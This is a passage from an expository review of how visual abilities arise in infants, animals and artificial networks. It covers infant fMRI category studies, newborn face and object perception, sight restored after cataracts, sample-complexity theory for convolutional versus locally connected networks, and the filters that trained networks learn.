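In the largest study of this kind, *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned 130 awake two-month-olds, and 65 of them again at nine months. After discarding scans with too much movement, they had data from 101 infants at two months and 44 at nine months, as well as 17 adults for comparison. The pictures avoided faces and scenes and showed three examples of each of 12 categories: cats, birds, crabs, squirrels, rubber ducks, food, dishware, towels, trees, fences, shopping carts and supermarket shelves. Each picture grew larger for three seconds to hold the infants' attention, while nursery rhymes played.

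The researchers looked for patterns across voxels, since a region with no "cat voxels" can still respond to cats in a characteristic way. Let $v_i^a$ be the list of voxel responses to picture $i$ in infant $a$. The similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$ is the average correlation

$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P}\operatorname{corr}\left(v_i^{a},v_j^{b}\right)$$

over all pairs $P$ of scans from different infants. For 36 pictures this gives a 36 by 36 table. If the region distinguishes categories, two different cats should be more similar in the table than a cat and a fence. The researchers can then correlate the table with one from adults, or with one calculated from a neural network's responses to the same pictures.

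In ventrotemporal cortex, the two-month-olds' table correlated with the adults' at 0.58, rising to 0.65 at nine months. Pictures from the same category evoked more similar responses than pictures from different ones, even after the researchers had allowed for size, elongation, colour and compactness. Responses also distinguished animals from inanimate things, weakly at two months and much more clearly at nine. Surprisingly, an object-selective area at the side of the brain showed no category structure at either age, although it comes earlier in the usual hierarchy. Categories can therefore emerge in ventrotemporal cortex before that area matures.

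This kind of pattern analysis shows that a region's activity contains information about categories, but not that a baby uses the information or knows what a cat is. In behavioural tests, infants don't distinguish animate from inanimate things until about ten months. The information is also weak, since the average correlations in the two-month-olds' ventrotemporal table all lie within 0.01 of zero, and a clear structure emerges only after averaging more than 14,000 pairs of scans. A two-month-old's table was no more similar to the same infant's table at nine months than to another infant's. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the researchers resampled pairs of scans as if they were independent, although each scan belongs to more than a hundred pairs.

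The babies' brains may also be distinguishing something simpler than categories. The rubber duck grouped with the animals at every age, including in adults, which suggests that the grouping depends more on having an animal's shape than on being an animal. Four simple measurements cannot capture every visual feature that three cats share, such as fur and rounded outlines. *Deep Neural Network Models of Infant Visual Cortex* (O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same project, compared the brain patterns with similarities between the meanings of the category names. The two matched at nine months but not at two months.

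Fully trained convolutional networks fitted the babies better than an untrained one at every age, whether or not their training had used labels. The researchers had expected a network early in its training to fit best, since babies have seen so little. The results show that the features in the babies' brains resemble ones a network can learn from photographs, but the babies did not necessarily learn them, because evolution could have produced the same features.

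The infants' age is the main obstacle to deciding whether visual categories are innate. A baby who is awake for eight hours a day has about 500 hours of visual experience by two months. Much of it is blurred, and O'Doherty and colleagues think it may be too little to explain the categories on its own. They suggest that some innate readiness for categories works together with rapid learning, but they leave the question open. Comparing the premature and full-term babies in their sample could help answer it, but they have left that for later work. They counted age from the due date, so the 29 of 130 infants who were born early had been seeing for longer than full-term babies of the same corrected age. If visual experience builds the categories, the premature babies should be ahead, unless medical complications hold them back.

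### What newborns look at

In 1975, Carolyn Goren and colleagues moved cards in front of babies about nine minutes old. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a simple drawing of a face than to follow one with scrambled features. In 1991, Mark Johnson, John Morton and colleagues confirmed that newborns follow a face-like pattern further with their eyes, and found that this tendency fades during the second month.

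Johnson and Morton explained both findings with two processes, which they called Conspec and Conlern. Conspec is an innate mechanism that directs the eyes towards anything laid out roughly like a face, with two dark spots above a third. They placed it below the cortex, in older structures such as the superior colliculus. Conlern is a system in the cortex that learns what faces look like in detail. Conspec doesn't need a detailed template of a face, because it only has to ensure that Conlern receives plenty of faces to learn from.

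Critics think even three spots may be more than newborns need. In 2004, Viola Macchi Cassia and colleagues showed newborns photographs of faces with the features rearranged. The babies preferred arrangements with more features in the upper half, and showed no preference for a real face over an equally top-heavy scrambled one. But in 2005, Teresa Farroni and colleagues found that newborns lose their preference for upright faces when the image is a photographic negative. This would be expected from a mechanism tuned to dark eyes on lighter skin, but not from a general preference for top-heavy patterns. All sides accept some innate bias but disagree about how specific it is to faces.

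The deprived monkeys' indifference to faces may not count against Conspec, because the researchers did not show them faces until they were 90 days old, and a reflex like the human one could have appeared and disappeared by then. An earlier study by Yoichi Sugita reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces still preferred them, but Arcaro and colleagues point out that those monkeys' preference was not statistically significant.

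### Objects and core knowledge

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke makes a broader nativist claim. In her theory of core knowledge, infants start with a few separate systems for understanding objects, agents, number and space. Because of the object system, infants expect objects to hold together, move along continuous paths and affect one another only on contact. These expectations are innate content in the sense used earlier, because they describe the world.

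Most of the evidence comes from how long babies look at things. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block, with only its two ends visible. Once the babies lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The babies looked longer at the pieces, as if they had taken the rod to be whole and found the gap new, but only if the ends had moved together.

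In 1990, Alan Slater and colleagues gave newborns the same test and got the opposite result. The newborns looked longer at the whole rod, as if they had seen two separate pieces. Two-month-olds behave like older infants if the block is narrow, which suggests that the ability to see the partly hidden rod as whole develops gradually. But newborns may fail because of poor motion perception rather than missing knowledge. When Eloisa Valenza and colleagues replaced the smooth motion with a rod that jumped between positions, newborns responded as if it were whole.

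A second criticism is that longer looking may not indicate surprise. In Renée Baillargeon's experiments, infants of about four months looked longer when a rotating screen seemed to pass through a solid box, which she interpreted as surprise at an impossible event. Susan Rivera and colleagues later found that infants looked longer at the larger rotation even without a box, perhaps because there was more movement to watch. Experience also has quick effects. Scott Johnson and colleagues showed in 2003 that four-month-olds were better at anticipating where a ball would emerge from behind a screen after watching it move in full view for two minutes.

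These criticisms weaken individual experiments more than the general idea. An infant who learns about hidden objects in two minutes must either already treat the ball as a single thing that persists over time or have a learning system that learns to do so quickly.

### A motion cue that teaches about hands

Shimon Ullman's "proto concepts" need much less innate knowledge than Spelke's systems. In the model of hand learning he built with Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman in 2012, the innate motion cue is a mover event, in which a moving part of the image reaches a stationary part and makes it move or change. A hand picking up a cup is a mover event, but a curtain blowing in the wind is not, because the curtain moves without acting on anything else.

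The model learns from ordinary, unlabelled videos. Whenever it detects a mover event, it stores the piece of the image that did the moving, usually a hand, and learns what such pieces look like. It also learns where hands tend to be relative to the rest of the body. It then uses each kind of knowledge to improve the other. When it recognises a hand by its shape in an unfamiliar position, it learns about the position, and when it finds a hand by following an arm, it learns a new shape.

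The model learns about gaze from people's habit of looking at what they are picking up. At the moment of contact, the line from the face to the hand shows where the person is looking. The model stores the appearance of the face with that direction, and later estimates gaze from the face alone. Ullman and colleagues found mover events more effective than the other cues they tried. Hands are small, flexible and easy to miss in a video, so a learner that only looks for common patterns is unlikely to single them out.

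The model fits the behavior of the face-deprived monkeys fairly well. People wearing gloves fed and played with them, and the monkeys came to look at hands more than at faces. Arcaro and colleagues likewise suggest that a normal monkey could learn to look at faces through reward and attention to movement. Six-month-old infants distinguish a collision that sets an object moving from a similar sequence with a delay, but they have had half a year to learn the difference.

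### Sight restored in childhood

Some children are born with cataracts so dense that they see only light and dark. Project Prakash, founded by the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha, finds and treats such children in India, often many years late, and studies how their vision develops after surgery. Unlike newborns, these children can describe what they see.

In 2011, Richard Held, Sinha and colleagues used the project to test a question William Molyneux put to John Locke in the seventeenth century, whether a blind person who knew a cube and a sphere by touch would recognise them on first sight. Within two days of surgery, five patients aged 8 to 17 tried to match simple shapes. They were right 92% of the time when they saw both shapes and 98% when they felt both. When they had to pick out by sight a shape they had felt, they scored 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Those who took the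 test again improved greatly, in one case within five days, so the link between sight and touch seems to need a very small amount of experience.

Other abilities take longer. Yuri Ostrovsky and colleagues found that newly sighted people looking at a picture of overlapping shapes treated every patch of different brightness as a separate object. They did much better if the shapes moved, and some months later they could also separate still ones. Infants in the rod experiments showed the same order, first using common motion to work out which pieces belong together. Over months, the Prakash children also got better at telling faces from other patterns.

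Newly sighted children have some visual abilities almost immediately. In 2015, Tapan Gandhi and colleagues showed nine such children the Ponzo illusion, in which the upper of two equal lines looks longer because it lies between converging lines. The children saw the illusion within two days of surgery, so it cannot depend on years of seeing perspective in roads and railway tracks, which is how many textbooks explain it.

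If a child can do a visual task straight after surgery, the ability does not depend on earlier detailed vision. Failure is harder to interpret, because the child may have been born with the ability and lost it through years of deprivation. Even a short period of early deprivation can do lasting damage. Richard Le Grand, Daphne Maurer and colleagues tested people whose cataracts had been treated at two to six months of age. At least nine years later, they still had trouble telling apart faces that differed only in the spacing of the features. Either this ability has to be learned in those first months, or it is present from birth and needs early vision to maintain it.

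### Where the light comes from

A shaded disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom usually looks like a bump, and turning the picture upside down makes it look like a dent. The image itself is ambiguous, because a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below produce the same shading. If an observer combines the possibilities according to their probabilities, the odds for a disc that is bright at the top are

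$$\frac{P(\text{bump}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{dent}\mid\text{image})}=\frac{P(\text{light above})}{P(\text{light below})}\times\frac{P(\text{bump})}{P(\text{dent})}.$$

If bumps and dents are equally common and the observer gives a 90% probability to light from above, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of a bump. Either evolution or learning could have supplied the assumption that light comes from above, because the sun has been overhead throughout evolution and throughout nearly every animal's life.

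In a study published in 1970, Wayne Hershberger raised chicks in cages lit from below to test whether the assumption that light comes from above is innate or learned. He trained the chicks to tell real bumps from dents, then tested them with photographs that differed only in shading. If the chicks had learned about light from their surroundings, they should have read the shading the opposite way from normal chicks. Instead, they responded as if the light came from above. This is good evidence that the assumption is innate in chickens, since everything these chicks had seen contradicted it.

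In 2004, Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst found that training can change human adults' assumption about where light comes from. They let people touch the shapes they were looking at, and made what people felt consistent with a light source 30 degrees away from the direction each person had assumed. After training, people's judgements of shaded pictures shifted towards the new direction. Their judgements of how light or dark surfaces were also shifted, so they had not merely memorised answers about bumps and dents.

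The two findings are compatible, because adults could revise the assumption whether it was innate or learned. The species may also differ, since a chick has to peck accurately at food soon after hatching, while a human infant doesn't need to reach for anything for months. Carl Granrud and colleagues found in 1985 that seven-month-olds with one eye covered reached for the bump in a photograph of a bump and a dent, but five-month-olds did not. By seven months, an infant could have learned the assumption from sunlight and ceiling lamps, or an innate assumption could have matured.

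## How many training images locality and weight sharing save, in theory

A chick that assumes from the start that light comes from above does not have to learn this from examples. Locality and weight sharing, the two restrictions in a convolutional network, also reduce what the network must learn. For simple tasks, mathematicians can prove how much these restrictions reduce sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy.

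### What a separation proves

A sample complexity separation shows that one architecture needs fewer training examples than another on the same task. Proving it takes an upper bound, which is a number of examples that is enough for the better architecture, and a lower bound, which is a number below which the worse one must fail. The upper bound has to be smaller than the lower bound.

Comparing upper bounds for two architectures cannot show that one needs fewer training images, because a high bound may only reflect a weak proof. Pitas, Loukas and colleagues (2019), in *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds*, derived upper bounds from the size of a network's trained weights. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bounds were the same for convolutional networks and locally connected ones, which have locality but no weight sharing. The calculation accounted for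 the small filters but not for how a convolutional network treats shifted images.

A fully connected network can imitate a convolutional one by setting its distant connections to zero and using the same weights at every position, so it is impossible to prove that it needs more training images than the convolutional one under every training method. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) therefore proved lower bounds for an architecture together with its training algorithm.

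The argument rests on a symmetry. Suppose two people train fully connected networks on the same photographs, but one of them first applies the same "rotation" to every photograph's list of pixel values. Rotation here means mixing the pixel values in a way that preserves the distances between images, as shuffling them does, not turning the picture on its side. If both people draw their starting weights from a bell curve with no preferred direction, ordinary gradient descent gives the two networks equally good predictions, provided the test images are rotated in the same way. A fully connected network therefore gains nothing from the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together, and it has to be able to learn every rotated version of the task.

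In a simple example, each image has $d$ pixels, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that pixel. A learner with this symmetry can use only the overlap between a new image and each training image, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding pixel values. With fewer than $d/2$ training examples, the new image's non-zero pixel is zero in every training image at least half the time. Every overlap is then zero and the learner has to guess, so it is wrong at least a quarter of the time overall. A convolutional network with a one-pixel filter could learn the rule from a single example, because what it learns at one pixel applies to every pixel.

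In their main result, the images are random noise and the label depends on which half of the pixels has the larger sum of squares. The number of examples a convolutional network needs does not grow with the size of the image, while the number a fully connected network needs grows at least as fast as $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of pixels. The square arises because a rotation in $d$ dimensions has $d(d-1)/2$ free angles, or 4,950 for $d=100$, and each label provides at most one bit of information about them.

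Popular training methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, break the rotation symmetry but still gain nothing from the order of the pixels. To study these methods, Li and colleagues used images made of a row of black pixels with two white ones. The network must tell whether the white pixels touch or have one black pixel between them. With 1,000 pixels, a fully connected network needs at least 100 examples to reduce its average error to 25%. A two-layer convolutional network that fits nine training examples classifies every image correctly with 99% probability.

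### A pattern that can appear anywhere

*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task that is more like recognising an object than comparing the two halves of a noisy image is. The label depends on a small pattern that can appear anywhere in the image, as a cat can in a photograph. An image consists of $k$ patches of $d$ pixels each. The pattern is a list of $d$ numbers, scaled to length 1, that the learner does not know. To make an example, one picks a patch at random, puts either the pattern or its negative there, and adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of the image. The label is +1 for the pattern and −1 for its negative.

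Each of the three networks has one hidden layer of $k$ units, and in the locally connected and convolutional networks each unit receives a single patch. All three networks discard responses whose magnitude is below an adjustable threshold and add up the rest. With 100 patches and $\sigma = 0.1$, a perfect filter responds to the pattern with 1 or −1, and noise changes its response to every patch by about 0.1. The noise from the 99 empty patches adds up to about 1, as large as the response to the pattern, but a threshold of 0.5 removes nearly all of it.

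The table gives the bounds Lahoti and colleagues proved. $\Omega$ means "at least, up to a constant factor", and $\tilde O$ means "at most, up to constant and logarithmic factors". The last column leaves out $\sigma^2$ and the constant and logarithmic factors. It uses $k=100$ and $d=100$, as for a 100-by-100-pixel image cut into 10-by-10-pixel patches.

| Network | Lower bound | Upper bound | With $k=d=100$ |
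|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | $\Omega(\sigma^2k^2d)$ | – | at least 1,000,000 |
| Locally connected | $\Omega(\sigma^2kd)$ | $\tilde O(\sigma^2k(k+d))$ | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Convolutional | – | $\tilde O(\sigma^2(k+d))$ | at most 200 |

On these figures, locality cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of at least 50, and weight sharing cuts it by a further factor of at least 50. The gaps widen as images grow. For an image twice as wide and twice as high, which has 400 patches, the figures are 500 examples for the convolutional network, at least 40,000 for the locally connected one and at least 16 million for the fully connected one.

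The factor $d$ comes from learning a pattern with $d$ unknown numbers. A convolutional network uses the same filter in every patch, so it learns that filter from every image. A locally connected network has to learn the pattern separately in each of the $k$ patches. Only one image in $k$ has the pattern in a given patch, so each filter learns from about $m/k$ of the $m$ examples. Each filter needs about $\sigma^2d$ examples, so $m$ must be at least about $\sigma^2kd$. A fully connected network also learns $k$ separate patterns, but it has no information about where the patches are, so it has to search for each pattern among nearly all $kd$ pixels. It therefore needs $m/k$ to be about $\sigma^2kd$, which adds the second factor of $k$.

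By this reasoning, the convolutional network should need only about $\sigma^2d$ examples. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the extra $k$ in its upper bound to their analysis of gradient descent, though efficient learning may actually require it. Their proof uses two training steps. After the first, the filter's alignment with the pattern is only about $\sqrt{(k+d)/kd}$, or 0.14 here, where 1 would be perfect. This is enough for the threshold to suppress the empty patches, so the second step learns from a much cleaner signal.

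The figures in the table show how the requirements grow and are not actual numbers of images. The formal theorem for fully connected networks assumes that $\sigma$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt k$. With $\sigma=0.1$, all the figures fall by a factor of 100, and the convolutional network would need two examples. At that scale, the constants and logarithms omitted from the figures matter.

### When the pattern stays in one place

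Weight sharing saves examples in this task because the pattern moves. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, studied a task where the pattern's position is fixed but unknown. Each input is a row of $n$ values, each +1 or −1, and the label depends on $k$ consecutive values at that position. They proved that if $k$ is about $\log n$, gradient descent can train a convolutional network of moderate size to solve the task, while a fully connected network fails unless it is enormous. Their proof for the convolutional network never uses weight sharing, so it also applies to a locally connected one.

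The hard case is a label equal to the product of the $k$ values, because getting even one of them wrong makes the answer useless. With 1,000 values and $k=10$, there are 991 sets of ten consecutive values, but about $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets of any ten. The random starting weights of a fully connected network do not favour consecutive values, so training has to find the right set among all $2.6\times10^{23}$. At the start of training, the network's error barely changes whichever way the weights move, so gradient descent gets stuck.

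This result is about computing time. About 80 examples contain enough information to pick out one possibility from $2.6\times10^{23}$, so a learner with unlimited time would not need many more. Locality can therefore make a task feasible even when it saves few examples.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also trained networks on rows of handwritten digits, where the label depended on whether the sum of the middle three digits was odd or even. The convolutional and locally connected networks did well at every row length, while the fully connected network did no better than chance on rows of 19 digits. The locally connected network clearly beat the convolutional one, probably because only the middle of the row mattered and the convolutional network had to use the same filter everywhere. When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits instead, the fully connected network did much better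 than the other two on short rows, and all three did poorly on long ones.

*Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) also singles out locality. It analyses how the stability of gradient descent pushes a network towards simpler solutions, and finds that small receptive fields are enough for this effect, even without weight sharing. Weight sharing is still useful when the same thing can appear in different places, as it can in most photographs.

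### What small filters gain and lose

Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, tried to separate the contributions of weight sharing, equivariance and locality. They bound the gap between a network's error on new images and its error on the training images. For a network that averages its responses over all positions, the gap is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

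$$2\sqrt{\frac{O}{N}}\,\frac{b\,M_1M_2}{\sqrt m}+4\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $b$ limits the size of the images, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ limit the size of the output weights and the filters. $N$ is the number of positions, and $O$ is the largest number of patches that any one pixel belongs to. If the filters cover the whole image, $O=N$ and the first square root is 1. With 3-by-3-pixel filters on a 32-by-32-pixel image, each pixel belongs to 9 of 1,024 patches, and the first square root is 0.094. Without locality, shrinking the first term as much would take about 114 times as many examples.

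The bound is the same for some forms of weight sharing that do not make a network equivariant. This is possible because the bound makes no assumption about the images. Equivariance can help further if the task has the matching symmetry, as when the correct label for an image remains "cat" after the cat is shifted.

A drawback of very small filters is that they cannot respond to stripes of one width while ignoring slightly wider or narrower ones. This follows from the uncertainty principle. In a row of $N$ positions, a filter made of only $B$ frequencies must cover at least $N/B$ positions, so in a row of 64, a filter with four frequencies must cover at least 16. Gabor filters are a good compromise, since they are compact and still fairly selective for stripe width.

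In experiments on rotated photographs, Behboodi and Cesa limited the frequencies in the filters. Filters with only low frequencies gave the smallest gap between training and test error, but mostly because the networks fitted the training images badly, and a small gap is useful only if the training error is also small. Allowing higher frequencies improved accuracy on new images up to a point.

### From the proofs to photographs

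None of these tasks has the statistics of natural images, in which neighbouring patches tend to look alike. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, calculated how this similarity affects learning. In their setup, a network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed convolutional network, using each example once. If the contents of the $P$ positions are unrelated, a convolutional learner is exactly $P$ times faster than a locally connected one, so it needs $P$ times fewer examples. For the first layer of ResNet described earlier, which has 12,544 positions, this would be a 12,544-fold saving.

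Correlations between positions can reduce the convolutional network's advantage, presumably because $P$ similar patches contain less information than $P$ independent ones. When both networks use the same learning rate, the locally connected network even ends up with the lower error. When each learning rate is tuned to the length of training, the locally connected network has the lower error early on and the convolutional network has it later. The factor of $P$ is therefore a poor estimate of the saving on photographs.

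The proofs rely on other simplifications too. In the task of Lahoti and colleagues, the pattern always fits inside one patch, whereas a real cat can straddle the border between two, change its pose or stand behind a fence. The background is pure noise and contains no other object. Nearly all the results concern networks with one hidden layer. Behboodi and Cesa extended their bound to deeper networks, but it grows by a factor of $\sqrt N$ with each added layer, and they acknowledge that such bounds generally match the behaviour of deep networks poorly.

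*Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which locally connected networks did as well as convolutional ones when both were shallow, but fell behind when the networks were large and the tasks hard. The theory therefore proves a large benefit of weight sharing in shallow networks, where experiments have found little. This is most likely because the pattern in the theoretical task moves, which makes weight sharing unusually valuable.

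The lower bounds also assume random starting weights with no preferred direction, so they do not apply to a locally connected network that starts with edge detectors at every position. Such a network is a better model of the eye and visual cortex when the eyes first open.

### How a brain could do without shared weights

V1 has locality but, as far as anyone knows, no weight sharing. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) calls exact weight sharing between neurons "a requirement with no empirical support" but describes local connectivity as very realistic. Fukushima had the same doubt about weight sharing in the neocognitron in 1980, and it also applies to weight sharing in vision transformers. If the theory applied directly to animals, an animal without weight sharing would have to learn each object again at every position.

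The visual cortex may get the effect of weight sharing through evolution. If genes largely specify the early filters, the same wiring rule can operate across the whole cortex, and no cell has to copy another's weights. The filters that form before an animal sees support this idea, but spontaneous activity and vision also shape how filters develop, so genes don't fully specify them.

Similar input could make filters alike without a detailed genetic plan or shared weights. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault describes this possibility in xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* and credits it to Blake Richards. If every part of the visual field receives images with the same statistics, and every patch of cortex follows the same learning rule, the patches will learn similar filters. Retinal waves could have this effect before birth or eye opening, since they sweep across the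 whole retina.

Learning the same filter separately at each position also takes fewer extra images for edges than for cats. The locally connected network in Lahoti and colleagues' task needs so many examples because each patch contains the pattern in only one out of $k$ images. Nearly every patch of a natural scene contains some edge or texture, so the filters at all positions can be trained on the same image. An adult's eyes move about three times a second, providing about 10,000 new images an hour, none of which needs a label.

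Eye movements may reduce the number of images needed to learn faces and other objects that appear in one place at a time. People see fine detail only near the centre of gaze, and they turn their eyes to whatever they want to recognise, so the brain might need the machinery for recognising complicated objects only in that part of the visual field. In the theory's terms, looking at an object always moves the pattern into the same patch. The locally connected network's lower bound for $k=d=100$ would then fall from 10,000 to 100 without any weight sharing.

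The maps in newborn monkeys fit this idea, because face patches later form in the region connected to the centre of gaze. An animal must also find objects before it can recognise them, and a crude preference for face-like patterns or movement could be enough for that. But people can read large letters well away from the centre of gaze. Either they learned the letters separately at each position, or what they learned at one position carries over to others.

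### Recognition at a position never trained

Experimenters can distinguish these possibilities by teaching someone an unfamiliar shape at one position on the retina and testing them at another. In 1990, Tatjana Nazir and Kevin O'Regan found that people who had learned to tell dot patterns apart at one position did worse at others. In 2008, David Cox and James DiCarlo trained monkeys to make difficult distinctions between new objects that always appeared at one position. Afterwards, neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex distinguished the objects better at that position than at a matched position where the monkeys had not seen them. A convolutional network that pools its responses over all positions would show no such difference.

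Other results show much more transfer. In 2021, Ryan Blything, Valerio Biscione and Jeffrey Bowers used an eye tracker to ensure that people saw new objects at only one position. The participants then recognised the objects with high accuracy as far as 18 degrees away, roughly the width of two fists at arm's length, so they cannot have learned each object separately at each position.

The difficulty of the task may explain much of the disagreement. Recognition of whole objects with distinctive shapes transfers well to new positions, but telling apart similar dot patterns or closely matched objects relies on finer detail. Adults have also had years to learn how the same object looks in different positions. Blything and colleagues found that convolutional networks passed a similar test if they had first learned to classify other objects at many positions. A brain could do the same without tied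 weights. Once its cells respond alike to familiar parts wherever they appear, it can learn a new object as a combination of those parts.

The visual system may use eye movements to learn which responses belong to the same object. When the eyes jump towards a cup, its image usually moves from the edge of vision to the centre within a moment. In a 2008 experiment, Nuo Li and DiCarlo swapped one object for another while a monkey's eyes were moving towards it. After an hour or two, neurons in inferior temporal cortex began to distinguish less well between the two objects at the position where the swaps had occurred, but not at a control position. So even in adults, some of these neurons' tolerance for changes in an object's position depends on continuing experience.

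Identical filters across the visual field might not be desirable. Mineault points out that the ground looks different from the sky and that hands tend to appear in the lower half of the visual field. The centre of gaze also has higher resolution than the periphery and no blue-sensitive cones. Without shared weights, each region can adapt to its usual input, and similar input can make filters alike only over limited distances. Mineault considers a convolutional network a good model of object recognition near the centre of gaze but a worse model of vision across the whole field.

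### Tying weights during sleep

Pogodin and colleagues looked for a way a brain could share weights. They first tried to substitute for weight sharing by showing a locally connected network shifted copies of each image, as eye movements would. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.9% without the copies and 85.0% with 16 copies of every image, compared with 88.3% for a convolutional network. They conclude that eye movements cannot close the gap, because an animal sees any one image in only a handful of positions. However, their shifts were only a few pixels, and the network had no signal that the copies showed the same thing. The monkeys' neurons seem to have used such a signal.

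Their alternative adds a phase that resembles sleep. Connections within each layer make a group of neurons at different positions receive the same input pattern $x$. Each neuron then compares its response $z_i$ with the group's average $\bar z$ and changes its weights $w_i$ by

$$\Delta w_i\;\propto\;-(z_i-\bar z)\,x-\gamma\,(w_i-w_i^{\text{init}}).$$

Suppose two neurons have weights of 0.2 and 0.6 for an input of 1. Their average response is 0.4, so the first part of the rule raises the first weight and lowers the second until both are close to 0.4. The second part, with a small $\gamma$, keeps the weights near their values at the start of the phase, so the neurons end up with the average of their learned weights instead of losing what they learned.

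The table shows ImageNet results from one training run per network. A batch is 256 images. Brain-Score is a set of tests of how well a network predicts both behaviour and recordings from monkeys' visual areas.

| Network | Accuracy | Brain-Score, average | Brain-Score, V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 63.5% | 0.357 | 0.493 |
| Locally connected | 46.7% | 0.349 | 0.542 |
| Locally connected, sleep every 100 batches | 54.5% | 0.351 | 0.523 |
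| Locally connected, sleep every 10 batches | 59.3% | 0.385 | 0.508 |
| Locally connected, sleep after every batch | 61.7% | 0.396 | 0.512 |

Without weight sharing, the network lost almost 17 percentage points, and sleep recovered most of them, but only when it was very frequent. If each glance counts as one image, 100 batches correspond to nearly two and a half hours of looking and ten batches to about 14 minutes, and animals do not sleep that often. A lower learning rate would let the weights drift apart more slowly, and Pogodin and colleagues expect that training longer at such a rate could make less frequent sleep enough.

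The scheme also needs precise wiring between cells at regular intervals, and these connections must be silent while the animal is awake. The relay between the eye and the cortex would have to produce the repeating patterns. In a simulation of 100 neurons, the rule made the weights nearly equal within minutes, but for the large networks the researchers replaced the weights with their averages. Neurons with similar preferences do have strong connections in the visual cortex, and synapses do change during sleep, but nobody has shown that they change in this way.

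The Brain-Score results do not settle whether brains share weights. The locally connected network without sleep predicted V1 best, although it was the worst at recognising objects, while the networks with frequent sleep had the best average scores. Most of the recordings behind the score come from cells near the centre of gaze, where filters should be most alike even without weight sharing. Mineault adds that Brain-Score's method of comparison could not distinguish a network with shared weights from one without them.

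## The filters that networks learn from images

Networks with locality and weight sharing still begin with random filters, so what their units detect depends on training. Researchers can read an artificial network's weights directly, whereas a physiologist has to measure a neuron's responses to many stimuli to find its receptive field. Each filter in the network's first layer is a small grid of red, green and blue values that can be displayed as a picture.

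### Edge and colour detectors in the first layer

AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, has 96 first-layer filters of 11 by 11 pixels. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it to name the objects in 1.2 million labelled photographs. Many of its filters became striped patterns at various angles and widths, much like Gabor filters, and others became coloured blobs. The network was too big for one graphics processor, so they split it across two that exchanged information only at some layers. In every training run, the filters on one processor became mostly colour-blind and those on the other mostly colour-selective. The task did not require this division, so it probably came from the limited connections between the halves.

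In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues catalogued the early units of InceptionV1, another network trained on ImageNet. They identified each unit from its weights, the photographs that activated it most, and artificial images computed to activate it as strongly as possible. Of the 64 first-layer filters, they classed 44% as Gabor filters and 42% as colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one colour on one side and a contrasting colour on the other. Some second-layer units responded to stripes at one angle regardless of their exact position, as complex cells do. Detectors for lines and tiny curves appeared in the third layer, and detectors for larger curves in the fourth.

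Training on photographs does not always produce edge detectors. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) describes AlexNets that learned without labels by repeatedly sorting photographs into clusters and learning to predict each photograph's cluster. On ordinary colour photographs, most first-layer filters detected only colour. Edge detectors appeared when the researchers preprocessed the photographs with a Sobel filter, which highlights edges by measuring how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. A network's early filters therefore depend on its objective as well as its images.

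In a vision transformer, the closest equivalent to first-layer filters is the matrix that turns each patch into a vector. Dosovitskiy and colleagues summarised the filters in one such matrix by their principal components, the independent patterns that account for most of the differences between the filters. The first 28 components look like soft blobs and stripes that become increasingly fine. These components are weaker evidence of edge detectors than AlexNet's filters, because principal components need not look like the filters they summarise. For example, small striped filters scattered over a patch would have components that spread across the whole patch.

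### How far the likeness to V1 goes

First-layer filters resemble V1 cells most closely in orientation, and the resemblance includes a bias that no engineer built in. In many mammals, more V1 cells prefer horizontal and vertical edges than oblique ones. Margaret Henderson and John Serences reported in 2021 that networks trained on upright photographs also represent angles near horizontal and vertical most precisely. When they rotated all the training photographs by 45 degrees, the angles that the networks represented most precisely rotated too. The networks' bias therefore comes from the photographs, which contain more horizontal and vertical edges than oblique ones.

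The likeness is weaker for spatial frequency, the number of stripes per degree of visual angle. In any one part of the visual field, V1 has some cells that respond to fine stripes and others that respond to stripes many times wider. An 11-pixel filter cannot fit a pair of stripes wider than 11 pixels, about a twentieth of the width of a 224-pixel image. Networks detect coarser patterns only in later layers, after they have combined and shrunk the first layer's output.

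A network receives colour as red, green and blue values, while V1 receives signals in which the retina has already compared the responses of different types of cone. In 2019, Anupam Garg and colleagues imaged thousands of neurons in macaque V1 and found many that strongly preferred coloured patterns and were also selective for orientation. The colour-blind and colour-selective halves of AlexNet look more like an old textbook account of V1, in which some cells handle shape and others colour.

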